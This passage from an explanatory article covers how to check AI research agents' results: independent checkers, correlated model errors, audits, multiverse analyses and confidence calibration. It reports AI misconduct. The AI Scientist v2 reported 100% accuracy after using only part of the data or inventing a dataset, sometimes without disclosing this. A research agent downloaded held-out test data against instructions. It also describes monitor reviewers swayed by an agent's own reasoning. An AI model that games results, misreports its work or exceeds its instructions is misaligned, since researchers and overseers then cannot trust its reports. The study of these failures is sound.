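Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. When a search turns up a pattern, Grosso and colleagues recommend testing it on independent data or correcting for the number of places searched.

The procedure still has gaps. The 2% correction assumes that the simulation is equally wrong in both ranges. A filter can also learn to recognise flaws in the simulation instead of the particle. It would then pass every simulated test but fail on real data, and Grosso and colleagues warn that standard validation may not catch this. Finally, nobody can hide the data again after the opening, so if an error comes to light later, the result may influence any repair, and months of work can lose their value.

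### What a proof assistant can check

Mathematicians can verify some results far more completely. They can use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

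Nobody has to read such a proof line by line to trust it, but people still have to check that the formal statement at the end matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one particular line. If someone had accidentally restricted the statement to zeros whose real part is greater than 1, Lean would have accepted a short proof, because there are no such zeros. The statement would be true but of no interest. Lean does the verification, and the validation that remains is reading the statement and its definitions, which is a small task compared with reading the proof.

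Grosso and colleagues write that this hard boundary lets agents in mathematics explore aggressively, because failures can still be detected. They say physics has no equivalent, since correctness there is probabilistic, specific to the field and often clear only in hindsight. Programming is somewhere in between. Posit, which makes data analysis software, notes that an agent can write tests for its own code and use the results to improve it, whereas in data analysis it is often unclear whether the answer is right.

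Lean can check whether a proof is valid because everything that decides this is in the file it reads. A proof assistant could in principle also prove that the planner's script subtracts one average from the other. But whether the result measures the effect of the lane depends on what happened on the street, which the table and the code don't fully record.

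## Independent checks by other models, replications and people

The value of a second opinion depends largely on what the checker knows or does differently from whoever produced the result. A driver on the bus route could tell the planner that the council retimed the traffic lights on 1 March, which a second run of the agent could not do because nothing in the table mentions the lights.

### What a checker shares with the author

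A check is more independent the less the checker shares with the agent that produced the result. A checker that runs on the same language model tends to make the same mistakes, as in the three eye clinic runs that all lost the same 184 eyes. A checker that shares the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read and written so far, starts from the same misunderstandings. If it reuses the agent's code or files, it also reproduces any bugs in the code and any gaps in the files.

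A step that favours high test scores can't also check whether a score is too good to be true. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. One, The AI Scientist v2, has a step that compares several finished experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave it sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The step never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards.

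The table ranks five checks from least to most independent.

| Check | What it still shares with the author | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its own work in the same run | Model, context, code, data and incentives | A number that contradicts the output above it |
| A fresh copy of the same model reviews the work | Model, code and data | A misunderstanding from early in the run |
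| Another vendor's model reviews the work | Code and data | A slip typical of the author's model |
| A person or model writes new code from the written workflow | Plan and data | Code that departs from the plan |
| An expert takes separate measurements | The question, and perhaps the field's usual assumptions | Missing or faulty data |

The order is rough, because the best check depends on where the error is. New code can expose a programming mistake, even if a copy of the same model writes it, but it won't expose a bad plan. Self-review is usually the weakest check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

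### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a batch of results. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors. If the same errors tend to escape both, the share is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A correlation of 0.5 gives

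0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

The first checker misses 20 out of 100 errors. A second checker with the same miss rate catches 16 of those 20 if its misses are independent of the first checker's, but only 8 if the two checkers' misses correlate at 0.5.

A weaker second checker can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first checker, the two together leave 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of errors undetected instead of 12%.

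Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. When n scores have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent scores. Nine judges whose scores correlate at 0.5 are therefore about as informative as 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of model judges, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title gives a similar figure.

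Adding checkers also adds false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. If two independent checkers each flag 10% of the sound results, then 19% of the sound results (1 − 0.9²) get at least one flag.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for models from 2025. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which of 500 calculation problems each model got right. The strongest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. If misses in checking correlate as strongly, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would miss the same 10% to 14% of errors. Solving a problem and checking someone else's solution are different tasks, so these figures are only a guide.

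*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, it is 0.04/0.36 ≈ 11% if their errors are independent and 0.12/0.28 ≈ 43% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Error agreement is the probability that the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. High error agreement is especially dangerous because matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

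Choosing another vendor's model should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed substantially more often. But agreement was also higher between models that were individually accurate, so the two strongest models available may share a larger proportion of their mistakes than two mediocre ones. The stronger pair can still miss fewer errors overall. If each model misses 10% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.65, both miss 0.01 + 0.65 × 0.09 ≈ 7% of errors.

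Models may also rate their own output too highly. Panickssery and colleagues found that language models recognise text they have written and rate it higher, and their experiments suggest that recognising it causes the higher rating. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) cites two later studies that qualify this. One attributes much of the preference to real differences in quality. In the other, about half of the previously significant cases were no longer significant when the test hid who had written each text.

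Consistent verdicts don't prove good judgement either. Dong and Chen cite a test of 21 model judges in which two were very stable when the test was repeated but had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affected their verdicts.

### Replication from the written workflow

A checker can write new code instead of reading the agent's. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this with two models. The analyst produces a workflow (the steps of the analysis in words), the code and a conclusion. The inspector receives only the workflow and a few details such as file names, and writes its own code. The result counts as reproducible if both programs give the same answer. If they don't, the analyst can revise its work. A person then judges whether the workflow makes sense, without having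 to read the code.

This check would probably catch the planner's date error. The workflow would describe a comparison of journeys before and after 1 March, and an inspector that read the dates correctly would calculate a different saving. The check would not reveal the retimed traffic lights, because the inspector follows the same plan.

Zeng and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 as analysts on 1,032 data analysis tasks, with GPT-4o as the inspector. Reproducible results were correct significantly more often than irreproducible ones. When the analysts redid irreproducible work with the inspector's feedback, their accuracy on those tasks rose by about 4% on average.

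Many reproducible results were still wrong. On the hardest of three collections, a set of 239 tasks from real scientific work, the inspector reproduced 71.6% of the results from OpenAI's o3-mini in its best setup. But no model in any setup answered more than 35.6% of the tasks correctly, so at least half of those reproducible results disagreed with the answer key.

A failed replication doesn't prove an error either. On the easiest collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the five, with 80.6% of answers correct, but the inspector reproduced only about half of its results. Its workflows probably left out details that were in its code. If the planner's replication fails, the next step is to compare the two scripts and find where they differ.

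Zeng and colleagues warn that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake, and they intend the framework to be used with a person. The framework mostly verifies that the workflow describes the code, which leaves the person free to validate the workflow.

### An audit by another vendor's model

Dong and Chen's proposed CrossAudit protocol separates the author model from the auditor model in three ways. The two models come from different vendors. The auditor receives the finished work but never the author's prompts or reasoning. Neither model has the credentials to change the other's records.

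Ordinary scripts first check things such as units and missing provenance, and no model can overrule a failed check. The auditor then compares the work with a rulebook written by a person. It can block the work only by citing a rule, and any other concern it raises counts as advice. If the author can't resolve a blocking objection within a set number of rounds, normally three, a person decides.

There is little evidence for the protocol. Dong and Chen planted 43 defects in 30 pieces of work and ran each configuration once. Another vendor's model then audited their repository and found that the trial's blinding had failed. They accepted the finding and concluded only that two vendors' models read the same rulebook differently, not that either reads it better.

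The audit that undermined the trial also counts in the protocol's favour, because it caught a flaw that the two researchers had missed. It led them to add two rules, one of which stops the next step unless a valid and current audit record exists. But this is a single uncontrolled case, and a fresh copy of the author's own model might have caught the flaw too.

### What to show the checker first

An independent checker who sees only the final report may lack the evidence needed to find flaws. Luo and colleagues tested this with four kinds of flaw in automated machine learning research. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, adding it by hand when too few projects had it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the projects once from the paper alone and again with the logs and code.

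| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half of the time, so the paper alone barely helped this reviewer. The papers often omitted information a reviewer needed. In a related experiment, the researchers secretly falsified 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% after using only part of the supplied data or making up a new dataset, and the system's papers sometimes didn't mention this.

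In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with newer models. Their research system saves a record of every step, which a separate audit agent can search. They took 50 claims that the system had made about a star classification project and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The audit agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the false ones.

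The audit agent's F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the agent flags. A perfect score is 1, and flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67.

The record also has to be easy to search. When auditors examined the record of Kosmos, a rival system, only three of six noticed that a data coverage figure had risen from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file. With the record of an ordinary coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

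Outsiders often can't get the records they need to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the execution logs or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

However, giving a reviewer more material does not always help if the material includes the agent's own explanation. In September 2026 Anthropic described a case in which a reviewing model flagged about 1% of an agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Anthropic also described a case that the reviewer would probably have missed if the reasoning had not mentioned the harm.

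The checker should see the agent's actions and outputs before its explanation. The planner can give the checker the question, the data, the code and its output, and ask for a written verdict. The checker then reads the agent's report and reasoning and notes any change of mind. A checker who has seen only two averages and the date 1 March may be more likely to ask what else happened that day than one who has already read that "the lane cut journey times".

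### What people catch, and what it costs

A human reviewer faces the same problem as a model, with far less time to read. Queen and colleagues generated a paper from one of their system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and planted errors in the paper. Eight people each had an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent they could question.

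The four people with only the paper and code reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The four with the audit agent reported 33, of which 14 matched. The remaining reports could be false alarms or real flaws that nobody had planted, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time reviewers would waste on false alarms. Each group had only four people, but the difference is large.

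One human participant challenged a supposed statistical inconsistency by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the audit agent withdrew the objection. The audit agent also found a real problem when it traced some suspicious predictions to held-out test data that the research agent had downloaded against instructions. Because the system had saved its state after every round, the researchers could return to the end of round 5, block the download and repeat only the later rounds.

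Review can also catch an invalid comparison between sound datasets. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that subtracted a historical reanalysis, which blends observations with a weather model, from a climate model's projection of the future, and interpreted the difference as climate change. Suppose the reanalysis puts a region's past average at 14 °C, while the climate model runs too warm and gives 15 °C for the same years and 17 °C for the future. The agent would report 3 °C of warming. The standard method subtracts the climate model's own past average from its projection, which gives 2 °C. Both datasets were correct and followed the usual conventions, and only a review caught the mistake.

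Human checks can take a lot of expert time. To compare their models with people, Zeng and colleagues had two experienced analysts solve the 239 hardest tasks. The work took about 240 hours in total, or about an hour per task, and 66.5% of the analysts' answers matched the answer key. This is closer to the time needed for a full human replication than for a review, because redoing an analysis takes longer than reading one. Some of the mismatches may come from open-ended tasks where competent analysts can defend different answers.

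Many researchers conclude that checking is becoming the bottleneck. Dong and Chen warn that agents can produce plausible but wrong results faster than people can audit them. Queen and colleagues argue that making scientists read tens of thousands of lines of code defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

Automated review can greatly reduce the amount of checking people have to do. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a person needs an hour to check each one fully, or 1,000 hours for all of them. Luo and colleagues' reviewer, when given logs and code, caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates it would flag 78 wrong results and 270 sound ones, which people could check in 348 hours. The 652 results left unchecked would include 22 wrong ones, an error rate of about 3%, compared with 10% for the original 1,000. A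 newer reviewer might do better, since theirs was a small model from 2025.

The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. In the DiscoveryAgent tests, each false claim contradicted something in the record. Queen and colleagues stress that their scores measure how well auditors detect such errors, not whether the science is correct. If an agent uses an unsuitable method but records it accurately, the auditor has no contradiction to find. Automated review therefore saves the most time on verification, and experts should spend much of that time judging whether the method suits the question.

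They should also check a random sample of the results that the automated reviewer passed, because otherwise nobody will find the errors it missed. The sample has to be fairly large, because if an expert checks 50 of the 652 unflagged results and finds nothing wrong, as many as 6% of the 652 could still be wrong.

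## When defensible analyses of the same data disagree

An analysis can pass every check and still depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently. In the bus lane example, leaving out the day of the burst water main raised the saving from 1.4 to 2.1 minutes. Researchers have given many teams the same data and question to measure how large this analytic-choice uncertainty can be.

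In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). The teams reported odds ratios, the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one. These ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

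In 2024, Menkveld and colleagues published a similar experiment in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about how well a market works. The estimates varied between teams about as much as a single estimate would vary from sampling error, as Gao and Xiao explain in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). Menkveld and colleagues called this spread the "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error. The project involved 343 researchers and took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

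### Running every combination

A single analyst can also explore the alternatives. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Gao and Xiao call a choice with two or more defensible options a fork. Suppose the planner also has to decide whether to keep a school holiday week in February, when the roads were quiet. Two forks with two options each give four specifications, with these savings in minutes:

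| | Holiday week kept | Holiday week left out |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the burst main left out | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Day of the burst main kept | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A specification curve plots the same results in a chart. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, here 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.4, and marks the options that produced each one below it. The two lowest estimates both come from analyses that keep the day of the burst main, so a reader can quickly see that this choice affects the estimate most. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to open-ended questions such as whether people should fear death.

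Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed specification curves, include a specification only if it is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. An average over passengers instead of journeys would not belong in the planner's table because it answers a different question. A multiverse also can't reveal an error that all its specifications share, such as including the effect of the retimed traffic lights in all four savings.

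### How an agent's instructions move the answer

Bertran and colleagues used agents to repeat the many-teams experiment cheaply. They collected 4,946 runs on three datasets: the soccer data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long series of US election surveys. The agents ran on two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The researchers specified which quantity to estimate, so the agents' disagreements could not come from choosing different estimands.

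They also wrote five versions of the prompt, which they call personas. One was neutral, one had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false, and one had it expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two told the agent to search for the specifications that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger of these added that it did not matter how the agent found them.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. Among those runs, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed between the sceptical persona and the strongest confirmation-seeking one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial.

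The agents reached these different conclusions through ordinary analysis choices. In the programming trial, the confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. In the soccer data, the sceptical agents more often accounted for repeated observations of the same player, which usually widens the confidence interval.

The audit caught many of the worst analyses, rejecting 57% of runs with the strongest persona and 21% with the sceptical one. But the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test and the one whose runs were rejected least often (18%). Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient towards its own model.

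Few users would tell an agent to find support no matter what, but a much milder prompt can also influence the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) only assigned each agent a belief, for instance that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 specifications in ten rounds and chose one to report.

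On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs reported average effects that differed by 0.020. Human teams with opposite views differed by 0.028 on the same data. After the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which should remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

In the first round the two groups of agents got nearly identical results but interpreted them differently. One agent took a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support. Another, with the opposite belief, saw essentially the same association, blamed it on differences between countries and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, which makes this kind of bias hard to detect in a finished report. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports on four questions (86%), and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Balaji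 and colleagues attribute the 86% to Bertran and colleagues, whose own figure is 67%.

### Shares or dollars

Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, without assigning them a persona or a fixed measure. Each agent worked in isolation because agents in earlier trials had found and copied one another's results. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

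The agents estimated an average change per year for each hypothesis. Gao and Xiao measured disagreement by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The smallest range was 0.43 percentage points a year, for one measure of trading costs, and the largest was 10.69, for trading volume.

The agents disagreed over volume because some counted the shares traded and found a fall of 4.6% a year, while others counted their value in dollars and found a rise of 6.1% a year. Both can be true if the share price rises. For example, if investors trade 100 million shares at $200 one year and 90 million at $300 in a later year, the number of shares falls by 10% while the value rises from $20 billion to $27 billion.

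This choice explains 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates. Among agents that used the same measure, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. The agents therefore disagreed about what "volume" meant, and one more sentence in the instructions to define it would have removed most of the disagreement.

Other disagreements are harder to settle in advance. Researchers can judge a market's efficiency by testing whether each price movement helps to predict the next. Agents that kept the sign of the correlation between successive movements found a fall of 0.6% a year, while those that used its absolute size found a rise of 1.6%. For another measure of trading costs, the most important analytical choice explained only 14% of the variance in the agents' results.

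Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews by other AI agents and let it revise its work. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the spread stayed almost the same. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

In the last stage, the agents read the five top-rated reports. The spread then fell by 80% to 99% within the measures they converged on, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. With no analytical reason, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Sixty agents had started with shares. If the other 90 all started with dollars, about 97 would have ended up with shares and 53 with dollars, so the group was still divided. Agreement among agents is therefore poor evidence that they are right if they have read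 one another's work.

### Adding the two uncertainties

Miao and colleagues express the total uncertainty in an estimate as the sum of two variances:

total variance = average variance within an analysis + variance between analyses.

The first term is the statistical uncertainty, averaged over the possible analyses. The second is the analytic-choice uncertainty. Suppose each analysis has a standard error of 2 and the results of different analyses have a standard deviation of 3. Variances are squares of these numbers, so the total is

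√(2² + 3²) = √13 ≈ 3.6.

A 95% interval would then extend about 7.1 to either side of the estimate instead of the 3.9 that the standard error alone implies.

This sum is an approximation because different analyses of one dataset disagree partly by responding differently to the same noise, so adding the observed spread to the standard error can count some of the noise twice. The sum is also useless when the analyses measure different things. For example, an average of the 6.1% rise in dollars and the 4.6% fall in shares would not describe the change in either dollars or shares.

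In practice, the variation between analyses can be larger than the sampling error. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the interquartile range of the estimates was more than three times the typical standard error for four of the six hypotheses.

### Why agents are not a random sample

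The variance between analyses also depends on how often agents choose each one. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage on the same data and question with 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. A user who had run only these agents would have seen near agreement and might have concluded that the answer was robust.

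Nobody can draw a random sample of valid analyses, because nobody has a complete list of them or a probability for each. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation (the correlation between successive price movements), while all those on Claude Opus used the variance ratio.

Agents can also miss methods that people use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human finance teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may have favoured a trend line, but Huang, Menkveld and Yu's *AI "Errors"* (2026) also found that AI models repeating the finance experiment kept to a narrow set of methods. The models' estimates varied less than the human teams' and, on complex tasks, were systematically higher or lower than theirs.

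The share of runs that support a claim is therefore not the probability that the claim is true. If the analyses are valid and answer the same question, a wide spread in their results shows that the conclusion depends on how the data are analyzed, but a narrow spread may only mean that the agents didn't try the alternatives.

### A multiverse for ten published studies

Because many of their agents had rediscovered the same forks, Gao and Xiao built a system that lists the forks once and then tests them. It starts from a published paper's data and code, and no agent checks its own work:

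1. One agent records the paper's main claim for a person to review, and another reruns the original analysis. The process continues only if the rerun recovers the published estimate.
2. A brainstorming agent lists the analytical choices and the options for each, which came to between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A validation agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions for specification curves. It then selects the combinations to run and names the significance test, all before any new estimate exists.
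4. An implementation agent writes a script that runs the whole set.
5. A reviewing agent compares the script with the list and the data, and blocks the results if it finds a serious error.
6. Two more agents compare the decisive forks with what the paper's authors wrote about them, and assemble the report from the script's output.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. It reproduced each study's main estimate. The table shows the share of specifications that agreed with the published direction, and the share that also had p below 0.05 on the chosen test.

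| Paper | Specifications | Same direction | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary result | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
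| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The agents usually found an effect in the published direction, but it was often not statistically significant. In Paper C, a policy applied to whole areas, but the original analysis treated smaller units within each area as independent, even though they were all subject to the same policy. When the agents calculated uncertainty at the area level, the p-value for the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150, while the typical estimate remained about as large as the published one.

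These percentages don't directly measure a paper's quality. A percentage can be low even when the effect is real, because many equally good specifications would miss the significance threshold if the published analysis only just reached it. A high percentage can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 specifications supported the published result, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened, which suggests that they share a bias.

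The results of a multiverse analysis also depend on which model proposes the analysis choices. Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from another vendor, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test. For Paper H, the second model chose a different test and found support in 38% of specifications instead of none. For Paper I, it never proposed a control for existing trends that the first model had included in every specification, and support rose from 10% to 46% of specifications. Gao and Xiao recommend using several models and combining their lists of choices.

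The ten papers were not a random sample of the journal, so the table can't show how fragile published research is in general. Gao and Xiao also do not know how often their system raises a false alarm.

### Choices that no list contains

A multiverse can include only the forks that somebody has listed, and a fixed list can leave out decisive ones. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, with 21 categories for the soccer analyses. Balaji and colleagues examined 207 of those analyses and found that 33% of the 1,120 recorded items fitted none of the categories. They add that Bertran and colleagues give an example where an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

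Studies of human teams have the same gap. In a 2022 study, Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The features that the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Trading volume is an unusually simple case because one choice explains almost all of the variation.

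ForkSCOPE, Balaji and colleagues' system, derives the list from the analyses themselves. Language models divide each script into decisions, link each decision to the relevant lines of code and merge different descriptions of the same action. The system treats two actions as rival options at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in a single script, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

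Balaji and colleagues applied the system to 204 agent and 19 human analyses of the soccer data and extracted 3,946 decisions. They identified 17 forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and on which the analysts were divided. Among the agent analyses, the method for estimating standard errors was most strongly associated with the verdict. But the forks in their model explained only 49% of the variation in verdicts, and 29% in analyses not used to fit the model.

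The written reports alone would not have been enough to build this list. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions from the prose, and 53% of those made by the human teams.

An open-ended list creates a different problem, because nobody can run every combination. With only two options at each of the 17 forks, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 specifications. Somebody has to choose which forks to run, and Del Giudice and Gangestad, whom Balaji and colleagues cite, warn that a multiverse can become a "black hole" if nobody justifies the alternatives it includes. The person choosing could also pick the forks that give the answer they want. To discourage this, ForkSCOPE shows users which forks are linked to large differences in results, but not which way each option moves the results.

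### Cheap selection and routine disclosure

The same low cost that makes a multiverse affordable also makes it easy to search for a convenient result and report only that. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review, and 71% gave a negative estimate. If someone who wants a positive one draws ten of these at random, the chance of getting at least one is

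1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Ten specifications would cost about 16 cents at the researchers' rate of about 1.6 cents each. The final report would contain a single reviewed analysis, and readers could not tell that nine others had been run.

The remedy is to routinely publish the spread of results. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to treat the output of a data analysis as a distribution rather than a single number. This is easier with agents than with human teams because agents can log every specification they try, including those they discard.

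Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the valid analyses of the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses that give an estimate at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2% of the valid analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, then m = 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which takes the analysis as given, the m-value takes the data as given and measures how unusual the analysis is.

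Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human teams that had studied the immigration question. Of the teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried, so some results may look extreme only because the agents' analyses covered too narrow a range.

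Disclosure would also test authors' own statements about robustness. Five of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed contained an explicit statement about robustness that the paper's own data did not support. Gao and Xiao suggest that authors run a multiverse analysis before submitting a paper. If an alternative analysis changes the conclusion, the authors can explain why that analysis is unsuitable or admit that the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

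Routine checks can become something researchers do only to meet a requirement, though. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a blog post from February 2026, warns of perverse effects once "science as checklist" becomes policy. A researcher could also run several multiverses and publish the most flattering one. Researchers therefore need to disclose the prompts, the models, the total number of runs and their reasons for leaving options out. In the planner's case, that means choosing the four specifications before running any and publishing all four savings, from 1.4 to 2.4 minutes.

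## How well an agent can estimate its own chance of being right

A published range of savings shows how much the answer depends on defensible choices, but not how likely the agent is to have made a mistake. The planner could ask the agent how likely its 2.1 minutes is to be correct, and it might answer "90%". One result can't show whether that 90% is reliable. Checking it requires asking the agent many questions with known answers and comparing its stated confidence with how often it was right.

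### Calibration and discrimination

If a confidence score is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 results scored at 90% are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct results above incorrect ones. The table gives scores for six made-up results, with y = 1 for a correct result and y = 0 for an incorrect one.

| Result | Confidence c | Outcome y | (c − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
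| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| C | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| E | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| F | 0.55 | 0 | 0.3025 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n results into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where bin b has n_b results with an average confidence of c̄_b, and a share ȳ_b of them are correct. A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.90 and two of the three are correct, a gap of 0.23. D, E and F have an average of 0.60 and one is correct, a gap of 0.27. Each bin holds half of the results, so the ECE is 0.25.

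The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

The last column adds up to 1.62, which gives 1.62/6 = 0.27. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect result, in which the correct one has the higher confidence:

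AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number correct × number incorrect).

There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs here. A ranks above all three incorrect results, and C and D each rank above E and F, so the AUROC is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

Suppose someone ignores the agent and gives all six results a confidence of 50%. Half of them are correct, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.25, which is better than the agent's. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. These identical scores can't help the planner decide which results to check first. The agent's scores are still useful for this despite their poor calibration, because checking the three lowest-scored results would find two of the three errors.

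Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If results given 90% confidence turn out to be right only two thirds of the time, a developer can relabel them as 67%. This recalibration requires a set of runs with known outcomes. It normally keeps the results in the same order, so it doesn't help rank right results above wrong ones. In a test on 300 runs, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, while even 200 did not improve discrimination.

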